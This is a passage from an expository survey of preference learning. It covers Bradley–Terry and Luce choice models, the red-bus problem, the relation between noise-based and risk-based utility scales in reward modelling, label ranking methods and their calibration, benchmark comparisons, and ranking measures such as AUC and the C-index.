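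ln [1 / (1 + e^−(u(winner) − u(loser)))].

At the maximum, each wine's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The best utilities for A, B and C are about 0.86, 0 and −0.86. They give A a 70% chance against B, B a 70% chance against C, and A an 85% chance against C. A's expected wins are then 14 + 17 = 31, which matches its actual total.

Developers fit reward models with the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how training adjusts the network to raise the likelihood of the recorded choices. Methods for label ranking and object ranking can fit their scoring functions the same way.

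The data do not determine the utilities completely, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves their differences, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. This is equivalent to multiplying all the weights by the same positive number. Researchers commonly remove the ambiguity by making the weights add up to 1 (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026, *Calibrated Preference Learning*). If the comparisons fall into two unconnected groups, such as wines compared only with wines and beers only with beers, a different constant can be added to each group's utilities without changing the probabilities of those comparisons.

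The unit of utility is arbitrary too. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) includes a factor β in the logistic model, so that the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to β(u(A) − u(B)). A large β means little noise. Doubling β and halving all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so most researchers set β to 1. This ambiguity makes it difficult to compare utilities between people. If the utilities of the same two wines differ by 2.2 for one taster and by 1.1 for another, the first may care twice as much about the difference or may choose with half the noise.

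Maximum likelihood can also fail to give a finite estimate. If A wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as u(A) grows. Adding a penalty for large utilities keeps the estimate finite, but the estimated gap between A and the other items then depends on the penalty.

Even a finite estimate can imply the wrong probabilities. Thies and colleagues tested popular label ranking methods and found that they were often poorly *calibrated*, meaning that their predicted probabilities did not match how often each outcome occurred. A poorly calibrated method can still put labels in the right order, but the differences between its scores will be wrong.

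### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom has a well-known counterexample. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. According to the axiom, the commuter must still choose the car and the red bus equally often. The two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three alternatives gets 1/3, and the car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But the commuter has no reason to drive less after the blue bus is added, so the car's share should stay at 1/2 and each bus should get 1/4. Debreu made this objection in 1960, using recordings of classical music instead of buses.

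The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* fails here. (This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) The error comes from treating the disturbances as independent. On a day when the commuter dislikes the idea of a crowded bus, both buses should lose utility. The multinomial logit instead gives the blue bus its own random draw, so it can still beat the car when the red bus does not.

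Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal this problem. If the commuter is equally likely to choose either alternative in each of the three pairs, Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal utilities. The problem appears only when all three alternatives are available at once. A researcher who collects only pairwise comparisons therefore has no evidence about whether the fitted utilities predict choices among more than two alternatives.

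One repair is the *nested logit*, which groups similar alternatives into nests and lets the disturbances within a nest be correlated. A nest has weight (Σ e^(u/λ))^λ, where the sum runs over the utilities u of its members and 0 < λ ≤ 1. If the car and both buses have utility 0, the car has weight 1 and the nest of buses has weight 2^λ, so the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is 1/3 when λ = 1, as in the ordinary model, and 41% when λ = 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as λ approaches 0.

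The correlation also changes the utility difference that a choice frequency implies. Within a nest, the odds of choosing one member over another are e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is their utility difference. With λ = 0.5, if the commuter chooses the red bus over the blue one 75% of the time, their utilities differ by 0.55. If the commuter chooses the car over a bus 75% of the time, the difference is 1.10. The buses share much of their noise, so a smaller utility difference produces the same choice frequency.

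Another repair is the *mixed logit*, in which the utilities themselves vary, usually from person to person. Suppose half the commuters give the car a weight of 99 and each bus a weight of 1, while the other half give the car 1 and each bus 99. The car's share is 50% when the only alternative is the red bus, and adding the blue bus lowers it only to about 49%. The population as a whole violates Luce's axiom even though every commuter obeys it. McFadden and Kenneth Train later proved that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. The drawback is that the researcher has to estimate how tastes vary as well as their average.

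### Noise as the unit of utility

If a person always chose A over B and B over C, the choice frequencies would reveal only the order of the three. Choices can show how far apart the alternatives are only if they vary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a version of this for programs that learn a reward from comparisons. With unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise determine more about the reward than noiseless comparisons. They stress that this result depends on the precise form of the noise and on having enough repetitions to know every choice probability exactly.

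Noiseless comparisons, like any preferences between sure outcomes, do not determine choices under risk. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a risky action is equally likely to give a prize r or a loss of 10. On average, it beats a guaranteed reward of 0 only if r is greater than 10, but noiseless comparisons are the same whether r is 1 or 100.

A utility scale can be derived from noisy choices without assuming a particular curve, such as the logistic. Davidson and Marschak define a utility function as one for which u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d) exactly when the person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d. Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives conditions under which such a function exists. Besides continuity, the main condition is that if the person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, they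 also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. The function is then unique except for its zero point and unit, so it is cardinal, and deriving it requires no questions about lotteries.

The definition fails when people always make the same choice. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always prefer six cents to five cents and $5,000 to nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the two differences in utility would have to be equal, which they call "intuitively absurd". They therefore restrict the theory to sets in which no alternative is always chosen over another.

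### Whether noise and risk give the same scale

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility takes its unit from attitudes to risk. Consider the drinker whose von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the Malbec, the Biferno and the Sauvignon Blanc are 1, 0.6 and 0. Suppose that in everyday choices she takes the Malbec over the Biferno 75% of the time, and the Biferno over the Sauvignon Blanc equally often. Her Bradley–Terry utilities are then 2.20, 1.10 and 0, which put the Biferno halfway between the other two. Someone who averaged these utilities would predict that she has no preference between the Biferno and a coin toss for one of the other two, but she prefers the Biferno, because its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is 0.6 and the coin toss's is 0.5.

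Both scales describe her correctly, one by how often she chooses each wine and the other by which gambles she accepts. Sorting wines by their learned scores needs only the order, so either scale works. Taking a probability-weighted average of the learned scores also requires assuming that the two scales differ only in zero point and unit.

Davidson and Marschak worked out what the noise-based scale would require to agree with expected utility. For any outcomes a and b, the person must choose a over an even chance of a or b exactly as often as they choose that gamble over b. The gamble then lies halfway between a and b on the noise-based scale, as expected utility requires.

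They tested some consequences of this theory on 17 Stanford students, who each made 319 choices involving small bets on dice. People in a pilot study had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so the experimenters never offered the same pair twice. Instead, they looked for cycles in sets of three related choices. Some sets tested whether the students ordered bets consistently, and others whether they ordered differences in utility consistently. Choosing an even chance of a or b over an even chance of c or d implies that the utility of a exceeds that of c by more than the utility of d exceeds that of b. Random choice would produce about 19 cycles in the 76 sets of each kind. The students averaged 10.4 for bets and 10.7 for differences.

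That is good evidence against random choice, but weaker evidence that the scales agree. Davidson and Marschak left out sure amounts of money because people might like or dislike gambling itself. So no student chose between a gamble and one of its own outcomes, which would have been the direct test.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended a closely related premise in *Expected subjective utility* (1984), that a rational person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility matches a subjective scale whose unit is the smallest difference the person can notice. His argument concerns what is rational, so it does not show that the scales agree for people who make the Allais choices.

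Work on reward learning usually leaves unstated the premise that the quantity that sets the choice frequencies is also the one whose average the policy (the rule for choosing actions) maximises. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the learned utility as a stand-in for the true reward, with researchers tacitly assuming that both would lead to the same best behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* presents the result that comparisons with logistic noise completely determine the best policy. The result is correct within the model, but the model already includes the premise.

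In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reject the assumption that how often people choose one answer over another measures how strongly they prefer it. They compare two improvements to a chatbot's answer, one that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the improved answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would assign the two improvements about the same value. Choice frequency depends on how easily people can see which answer is better, as well as on how much better it is. Real datasets make the problem worse because they usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so the fitted model has to infer the frequency from other pairs.

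They propose asking people how much they would pay for each improvement, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people. The amounts were more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This does not follow, because the model's assumption is about the noise in repeated choices between two answers, not about how the true differences vary across pairs. They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices, but some advantage was likely because only the first model was trained on the kind of data being predicted. Their spelling example is more convincing than either result. But willingness to pay is a third unit, and using it for decisions under risk requires the further assumption that utility rises in proportion to money.

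Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the premise more directly in *Utility Engineering*, though on language models rather than people. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted Thurstone utilities to the answers. The alternatives included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, so each lottery also received a utility from the choices. They then compared this utility with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, both for these lotteries and for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as an election. A language model may have learned to reason about expected value from its training text, so this is weak evidence about people, but the same design would work with human subjects.

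One way to avoid the premise is to train a reward model only to put answers in the right order, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes. The order is enough to pick the best of several finished answers, but not to choose between a reliable answer and one that may turn out either excellent or harmful.

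## Label ranking

Label ranking orders a fixed set of labels for each new instance, as a restaurant might rank the same four wines for every meal.

A *label ranker* is a function that assigns to every instance x a permutation τ of m labels. The number τ(i) is the position of label i, so τ(i) < τ(j) means that i ranks above j. Each training instance comes with a set of comparisons of the form "i over j". *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2008) does not require this set to be complete or consistent. One meal may come with a full order of the four wines, which amounts to six comparisons, and another with only one. Two identical meals may come with opposite comparisons. The usual theory therefore gives each instance a probability distribution over the m! rankings, and the aim is to predict the ranking with the lowest expected loss.

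Ordinary classification is a special case of label ranking in which each training instance supplies m − 1 preferences, for its single correct label over each of the other labels, and the user looks only at the top label in the predicted ranking.

*Multi-label classification*, in which an instance can have several correct labels, is another special case. A news article about the bankruptcy of a football club might belong under sport and business, but not under politics, science or travel. That gives 2 × 3 = 6 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect label, and none between sport and business. However, the predicted ranking does not show where the correct labels end. In *Multilabel Classification via Calibrated Label Ranking*, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2008) add an artificial label that sits below the correct labels and above the incorrect ones in every training example. The program ranks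 this label with the others and predicts that every label above it is correct.

A program can also learn a whole ranking from training examples that each have only one correct label. *A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking* (2020) shows that training a classifier for each pair of labels can be enough to order the labels from most to least probable, if the noise in the data meets certain conditions.

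### Kendall and Spearman distance

The *Kendall distance* is the number of pairs of labels that two rankings order differently. The *Spearman distance* is the sum of the squared differences in position, Σᵢ (τ(i) − τ′(i))².

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. The predictions C, B, A, D and D, A, B, C each have three pairs in the wrong order, so both have a Kendall distance of 3. Their Spearman distances, which are sums of squared rank differences, are 8 and 12. The second is larger because D is three places from its true position, and squaring gives large differences more weight.

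Researchers usually rescale both distances to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If D is the corresponding distance, *Kendall's tau* is 1 − 4D/(m(m − 1)) and *Spearman's rank correlation* is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)). Tau is easy to interpret because (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. For example, a tau of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that both measures penalize a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as much as the same mistake at the top, which may be a disadvantage. Someone who reads only the first few entries would want a different measure.

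### Ranking by pairwise comparison

Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues developed the design that trains a separate model for every pair of labels. It has four steps:

1. For each pair of labels, collect the training instances that include a comparison between the two, and ignore the others.
2. Train a classifier on these instances to estimate the probability that one label ranks above the other. Any type of binary classifier will do.
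3. For a new instance, get an estimate P(i over j) from every classifier.
4. Give each label its *Borda score*, S(i) = Σⱼ P(i over j), where the sum runs over all the other labels. Then sort the labels by score.

The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0. If the probabilities are shares of voters, an alternative's Borda score is its average number of points.

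The number of classifiers grows with the square of the number of labels, but the total training time need not. If n instances have d comparisons each on average, there are nd training examples, however many classifiers share them. If a classifier's training time grows with the square of its number of examples, training the classifiers separately takes time proportional to at most dn², while solving a single problem containing all the examples takes time proportional to d²n². The main drawback is storage, since simple linear classifiers require a list of coefficients for every pair of labels instead of one for every label.

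Any distribution over rankings satisfies P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, but the separately trained classifiers can violate even this weak condition. Hüllermeier and colleagues report that violations are not very likely in practice.

### Why the best ranking depends on the distance

Suppose that for some meal the estimates are 0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for A over C, and 0.95 for B over C. The Borda scores are

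- A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
- B: 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40
- C: 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50

The method therefore returns B, A, C, even though A is more likely than not to beat each of the others.

To see why this can be sensible, suppose 50% of guests have the order A > B > C, 45% have B > C > A, and 5% have A > C > B. These figures produce the three estimates above. A is the favourite of 55% of guests and the least favourite of 45%, while only 5% put B last.

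| Predicted ranking | Expected Kendall distance | Expected Spearman distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| B, A, C | 1.05 | 2.2 |

The ranking A, B, C has the lowest expected Kendall distance of all six, and the ranking B, A, C has the lowest expected Spearman distance. A restaurant should choose A, B, C if it wants to list the guest's favourite wine first, and B, A, C if it mainly wants to avoid starting with the guest's least favourite.

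Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that sorting by Borda score always minimises the expected Spearman distance if the estimated probabilities are correct. A label's position is 1 plus the number of labels above it, so its expected position is

e(i) = 1 + Σⱼ P(j over i) = m − S(i).

In the example, the expected positions of A, B and C are 1.9, 1.6 and 2.5. The expected squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed number is the variance of the quantity plus the squared distance between its mean and that number. If the program predicts the positions τ′(i), the expected Spearman distance is therefore

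Σᵢ (variance of the position of i) + Σᵢ (τ′(i) − e(i))².

The prediction affects only the second sum. If label i is ranked above label j but has a later expected position, swapping them lowers the second sum by 2 × (the gap between their predicted positions) × (the gap between their expected positions). The sum is therefore smallest when the labels are in order of expected position, which is the order of decreasing Borda score. In the example, the sum is 0.62 for B, A, C and 1.22 for A, B, C.

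The proof requires the probabilities to be correct, which Hüllermeier and colleagues call a relatively strong assumption. It shows that the last step of the method is sound, but not that the classifiers are accurate.

The expected Kendall distance also depends only on the pairwise probabilities. It is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that the prediction puts the pair in the wrong order. For the ranking A, B, C, it is 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.95, and for B, A, C, it is 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 1.05. A program can therefore switch from one distance to the other without retraining its classifiers. Finding the best ranking for Kendall distance is the same search that Cohen and colleagues proved NP-complete. With four labels, the program can still try all 24 rankings. With many labels, the Borda order is a reasonable substitute, since its expected Kendall distance is at most five times the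 minimum.

### Constraint classification

A program can learn a utility function for each label instead of a classifier for each pair of labels. *Constraint classification*, which Sariel Har-Peled and colleagues introduced in 2002, does this by turning the task into one binary classification problem. Each label i has a list of coefficients bᵢ, one for each feature, and its utility for the instance x is bᵢ · x, the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Ranking i above j then requires bᵢ · x − bⱼ · x > 0.

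Suppose a restaurant has three wines, the Malbec, the Chardonnay and the Sauvignon Blanc, and describes each dish by its richness and its acidity. A steak has the features (3, 1), and a guest preferred the Malbec with it to the Chardonnay. The method creates a list with a block of two numbers for each wine. It copies the features into the Malbec's block, copies them with reversed signs into the Chardonnay's block, and fills the remaining block with zeros:

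(3, 1, −3, −1, 0, 0).

Let b be all six coefficients joined end to end. The dot product of b and this list is the Malbec's utility minus the Chardonnay's. A linear classifier takes the list as a positive example and its negation as a negative example. Training searches for a b that puts as many examples as possible on the correct side of zero.

Suppose it finds b = (0.6, 0.1, −0.1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.8). Splitting b back into blocks gives each wine's coefficients. For the steak, the utilities of the Malbec, the Chardonnay and the Sauvignon Blanc are 1.9, 0.2 and −0.1, so the Malbec ranks first. For a ceviche with the features (1, 3), the utilities are 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1, so the ranking reverses.

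Another version goes through the comparisons one at a time. Whenever the current coefficients get a comparison wrong, it adds the instance's features to the preferred label's coefficients and subtracts them from the other label's. Log-linear models, a related method by Ofer Dekel and colleagues, can use the same utility functions but fit them by *boosting*, which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its remaining errors.

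Doubling every coefficient leaves every comparison unchanged, so the constraints determine only the order of the utilities. The size of the differences between them has meaning only under an additional assumption.

### Plackett–Luce with features

The Plackett–Luce model supplies such an assumption, since it derives the probability of a ranking from the labels' weights. In *Label Ranking Methods based on the Plackett-Luce Model*, Cheng, Dembczynski and Hüllermeier (2010) let the weights depend on the instance:

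weight of label i = exp(bᵢ · x).

This formula is log-linear because the logarithm of each weight is a linear function of the features. With the coefficients above, the three wines have weights of about 6.69, 1.22 and 0.90 for the steak. The Malbec comes first with probability 6.69/8.81, or 76%, and the full order Malbec, Chardonnay, Sauvignon Blanc has a probability of 44%. Doubling the coefficients would raise the Malbec's probability of coming first to 95%, so the data now determine the size of the coefficients as well as the order they produce.

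The program fits the coefficients by maximum likelihood. The problem is convex, so a numerical search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. To predict a ranking, the program computes each label's weight for the new instance and sorts the labels by weight.

If the model is correct, the resulting order is optimal for both distances, because a label with a higher weight beats one with a lower weight more than half the time and has a higher Borda score. The disagreement in the earlier example cannot arise. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Plackett–Luce implies that A beats C 96% of the time, not 55%. The model cannot describe a wine that guests tend to put either first or last.

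### Neighbours, trees and the Mallows model

A nearest-neighbour method does not need a formula that connects features to utilities. To rank the wines for a new meal, it finds the most similar past meals and combines their rankings. Cheng, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009), in *Decision Tree and Instance-Based Learning for Label Ranking*, do this with the *Mallows model*, in which rankings become less probable the further they are from a central ranking τ:

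P(π) = exp(−c × d(π, τ)) / Z.

Here d is usually the Kendall distance, c ≥ 0 measures how concentrated the rankings are around the centre, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three labels, one ranking is at distance 0 from the centre, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so Z = 1 + 2e^−c + 2e^−2c + e^−3c.

Suppose that three of the five most similar meals have the ranking A, B, C, one has B, A, C and one has A, C, B. The most likely centre is the ranking with the smallest total distance to these five, which is A, B, C with a total of 2. The most likely c makes the expected distance equal to the observed average of 0.4, so c ≈ 1.59 and A, B, C has a probability of about 67%. If the average distance were 1.5, as it is for rankings in random order, c would be 0 and all six rankings would be equally likely. A larger fitted c therefore means the prediction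 is more trustworthy.

The model can also use incomplete rankings. For example, the probability that A ranks above B is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings that put A above B. This sum is slow to compute when there are many labels, and in 2009 Cheng and colleagues listed faster inference from incomplete rankings as future work.

A decision tree groups the training instances by tests on their features, such as whether the dish contains meat. The learning algorithm chooses tests that make the rankings within each group as similar as possible, and the tree then predicts one ranking for all new instances that fall into the same final group. *Distance-Based Decision Tree Algorithms for Label Ranking* (Sá, Rebelo and colleagues, 2015) compares ways of measuring that similarity, including rank correlation in place of the Mallows model. Trees are attractive mainly because a person can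 read the tests that lead to a prediction.

### Benchmark results

Most standard datasets for label ranking began as classification datasets. Hüllermeier and colleagues converted them by training naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and ordering the classes for each instance by their predicted probability. The iris dataset, for example, describes 150 flowers by four measurements, and the task is to predict how naive Bayes ranks the three species for each flower.

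In their own comparison, all the methods used linear models. Pairwise comparison reached a Kendall's tau of 0.885 on iris, compared with 0.836 for the one-at-a-time version of constraint classification and 0.818 for log-linear models. It also led on glass, with 0.882 against 0.846 and 0.817, but log-linear models were best on wine, a small chemical dataset, with 0.942 against 0.933 for constraint classification and 0.921 for pairwise comparison. The differences in training time were larger. On vowel, which has 11 labels, pairwise comparison took about 0.9 seconds, constraint classification 12 and log-linear models 36. Another version of constraint classification, which used support vector machines, a slower type of classifier, needed more than seven days on one dataset of yeast genes.

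When Hüllermeier and colleagues deleted labels from the training rankings at random, all three methods still performed well, but pairwise comparison lost the most accuracy. They suggest that its extra coefficients make it more flexible, which helps only with enough data. Performance depended mainly on the total number of comparisons, so a few complete rankings were about as useful as many incomplete ones.

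In *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking*, Korba, Garcia and d'Alché-Buc (2018) convert each ranking into a list of numbers, predict the numbers by regression, and then look for the ranking whose list is closest to the prediction. One of their encodings has an entry of +1 or −1 for each pair of labels, depending on which ranks higher. The squared distance between two such lists is four times the Kendall distance, so the method aims at the ranking with the lowest expected Kendall distance. Finding the closest ranking under this encoding is NP-hard.

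To avoid the search, they also tested the *Lehmer code*, which records for each label how many of the labels before it in a fixed list rank below it. For the ranking B, C, A and the list A, B, C, the code is (0, 1, 1). The program can round each predicted entry separately and always obtain a valid ranking. Prediction is much faster, but the accuracy guarantee is weaker.

The table gives Kendall's tau on five of the converted datasets. The 2008 column comes from Hüllermeier and colleagues, and the others come from Korba and colleagues. Both groups used the same repeated tenfold cross-validation.

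| Dataset | Labels | Pairwise comparison with linear models (2008) | Plackett–Luce (2010) | Random forest (2016) | Kernel regression on pairs (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Wine | 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Glass | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Vowel | 11 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

No method is best on every dataset, and on the smaller datasets most differences between the last three columns are within one standard deviation. The large gain on vowel probably has little to do with the choice between pairs and scores, because the 2008 models were limited to straight boundaries between the labels, and pairwise comparison works equally well with more flexible classifiers.

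The choice of distance mattered far more in one test by Korba and colleagues. They also trained a model to minimise the *Hamming distance*, which counts how many labels are in the wrong position. This model was the best of theirs by that measure, but its tau on the wine dataset was −0.36, worse than a random order.

Later, *Improving Label Ranking Ensembles using Boosting Techniques* (2020) reported that a boosted combination of label rankers significantly outperformed earlier methods on 24 datasets.

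High scores on the converted datasets are weak evidence about human preferences. The target rankings come from a formula applied to the program's input features, so they contain little noise and a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce them. Scores on measured data were much lower in 2008, when Hüllermeier and colleagues also used five datasets in which the program had to predict, for each of 2,465 yeast genes, the order of several time points by the gene's activity. Pairwise comparison reached a tau between 0.13 and 0.33, so it ordered only 56% to 67% of the pairs correctly.

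### Calibration

Tau measures only whether the predicted order is right, not whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. In classification, calibration had been a research topic for decades, but Thies and colleagues were the first to define it for label ranking. They distinguish several versions:

- *Full-rank calibration*: among all instances that receive the same predicted distribution over the m! rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted.
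- *Rankwise calibration*: among all instances for which a particular ranking receives probability p, that ranking occurs with frequency p.
- *Sub-k calibration*: the predicted distribution over the orders of any k labels is calibrated. With k = 2, this concerns pairwise comparisons.
- *Top-k calibration*: the predicted distribution over the first k places is calibrated.

Full-rank calibration implies all the others, and none of the others implies it. Rankwise calibration can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a program gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 30% at both lunch and dinner, but the true frequency is 20% at lunch and 40% at dinner. With equal numbers of lunches and dinners, the overall frequency is 30%, as predicted. Full-rank calibration exposes the error if the program's predictions for the other rankings differ between lunch and dinner, because the two groups are then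 checked separately.

Neither sub-k nor top-k calibration implies the other. Thies and colleagues give an example with three labels in which every pairwise probability is correct but the probabilities of the full rankings are not.

| Ranking | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 |
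| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Each label beats each other label half the time in both columns. But B is the true favourite in one third of cases, and the prediction implies only one sixth. As with the red and blue buses, no number of pairwise comparisons from separate guests could reveal the mistake. A program that has learned only pairwise probabilities can therefore compute correct Borda scores but still miscalculate how often each label comes first.

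To test existing methods, Thies and colleagues divide the predicted probabilities into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of instances in each bin. They focus on two datasets of human preferences. One task is to rank 15 films for each of 602 viewers. The other is to rank six German parties for each of 170 people, using their answers to questions such as how conservative they consider the Christian Democrats.

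Ranking by pairwise comparison was the best calibrated method for pairs, partly because Thies and colleagues applied a standard correction for miscalibration to its classifiers and describe no such step for the other methods. When they converted its pairwise probabilities into Plackett–Luce weights to get probabilities for full rankings, calibration became poor. The pairwise estimates had been good, so the conversion, which imposes Luce's axiom, caused the problem.

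A Plackett–Luce model trained directly on rankings was also poorly calibrated overall, and the Mallows model was consistently the worst. But this Mallows model used a single centre and a single c for the whole dataset, so it could not adapt to the individual. The result does not show that the nearest-neighbour version, which fits both to similar instances, is also poorly calibrated.

The measure fails for long rankings. Fifteen films can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, so nearly every predicted probability is close to zero, and the gap between prediction and observed frequency is tiny even for a bad model. Thies and colleagues therefore count only the most common rankings, which together make up 95% of the observations. They recommend testing pairs first, then sets of three, and so on, because a model that is badly calibrated on pairs can't be calibrated on larger sets.

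Thies and colleagues also tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each question has four candidate answers, one of them correct. They treated the four positions as labels and converted the reward scores into Plackett–Luce probabilities that each answer is the best. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for the categories that test safety and whether an answer addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in the last two, a small error can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well.

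This test checks the predicted probabilities against whether each answer is correct, not against how many people prefer it. A reward model could pass and still misrepresent how much people disagree on matters of taste.

### Ties, abstentions and explanations

The data do not always support a full ranking. One response is *partial label ranking*, which allows ties in the predicted order. Juan Alfaro and colleagues have developed methods for this since 2021, including decision trees.

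Another option is to leave some pairs unordered. Volkmar Welker and colleagues rank one label above another only if the predicted probability of that order exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the earlier example yields only "B over C", and A has no fixed place. This avoids the choice between A, B, C and B, A, C, which depended on two probabilities barely above one half. In general, the remaining comparisons can still contradict each other, but Welker and colleagues proved that they do not if the probabilities come from a Mallows or a Plackett–Luce model.

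A tie is a prediction that two labels are equally good, while an abstention only indicates uncertainty about which is better. Pairwise methods can represent both. Utility-based methods can represent ties, but to abstain they need something extra, such as a probability for each comparison.

Flexible models also make it hard to see why one label ranks above another. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained neural network with readable logical rules. They surveyed people about recipes from an Italian cooking website and trained networks on the answers. They then had each network compare sampled recipes and used the program ILASP to find a short set of rules that reproduces its choices. Each rule adds a penalty if a recipe has a certain property, and a lower total penalty means a higher rank. The rules thus form a simple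 utility function. ILASP can approximate the network for all recipes or only for those similar to a given one.

The search for rules quickly becomes slower as the number of features grows, so Fossemò and colleagues first use principal component analysis to replace many correlated features with a few combinations of them. Even in the worst cases, this shortened the search and made the rules agree more closely with the network.

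The paper presents the task as label ranking, but its recipes have features, such as classes of ingredients, so the task is closer to object ranking. The rules also describe the network rather than the people in the survey, so if the network has learned a person's tastes badly, rules that explain the network accurately will be wrong about that person.

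## Instance ranking

Instance ranking uses graded examples to learn how to order new instances. A wine merchant, for example, may use the grades of past wines to rank the wines in a new shipment. The method learns a scoring function f and sorts the new instances x by f(x). It differs from label ranking, which orders labels for each instance, and from object ranking, which learns from comparisons instead of grades.

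*Ordinal classification* uses the same data, but the program has to predict the grade of each new wine. The predicted grade can also serve as a score, but wines with the same predicted grade are then tied. *Binary Decomposition Methods for Multipartite Ranking* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy, 2009) found in experiments that this approach consistently ranked worse than methods designed for ranking. Conversely, a ranker becomes a classifier if someone chooses cut-off scores between the grades.

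With two grades, such as good and bad, the task is *bipartite ranking*. With more than two, it is *multipartite ranking*.

### The area under the ROC curve

Suppose that five of ten wines are good (+) and five are bad (−), and that two programs order them as follows.

| Order, from the top | Accuracy if the top five count as good | Good–bad pairs in the right order | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + − + − − − − | 80% | 24 of 25 | 0.96 |
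| − + + + + − − − − + | 80% | 16 of 25 | 0.64 |

Both programs put eight of the ten wines in the correct half, but the first made one small mistake near the middle, while the second put a bad wine at the top and a good wine at the bottom. Counting correctly ordered pairs reflects this difference. There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair a good wine with a bad one, and the first order gets only one of them wrong. In the second order, the bad wine at the top is above all five good wines, and the good wine at the bottom is below all five bad ones. That makes nine wrong pairs, because the pair made up of these two wines is counted only once.

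The share of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting as half, is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection. The curve starts at the lower left of a square and follows the ranking from the top, moving up by 1/5 for each good wine and right by 1/5 for each bad one. Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of good wines ranked above that bad wine. In the first order, the five columns have heights 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 4.8/5 = 0.96.

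A perfect order has an area of 1, and a random order has an expected area of 0.5. A program can't raise its area above 0.5 by guessing the more common grade for every wine. If 90% of the wines are good, a program that gives every wine the same high score is 90% accurate, but its area is 0.5. Ling, Huang and Zhang argue in *AUC* that the area is in general a better measure than accuracy.

However, like Kendall distance, the area gives every pair the same weight, regardless of its position in the ranking. The orders −+++++−−−− and ++++−−−−−+ both have an area of 0.80, but a merchant who buys only the top-ranked wine gets a bad one from the first order and a good one from the second.

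### Measures for more than two grades

The *C-index*, or concordance index, is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all pairs with different grades. It equals a weighted average of the areas for each two grades, with weights proportional to the number of pairs. Suppose the merchant has 80 wines of grade 1, ten of grade 2 and ten of grade 3. A program has an area of 0.90 for grades 1 and 2, 0.95 for grades 1 and 3, and 0.50 for grades 2 and 3. Its C-index is

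(800 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.50) / 1,700 = 0.90.

The program cannot distinguish the best wines from the middling ones, but few pairs compare those two grades. The plain average of the three areas is 0.78, and it is the better measure if every distinction between grades matters equally.

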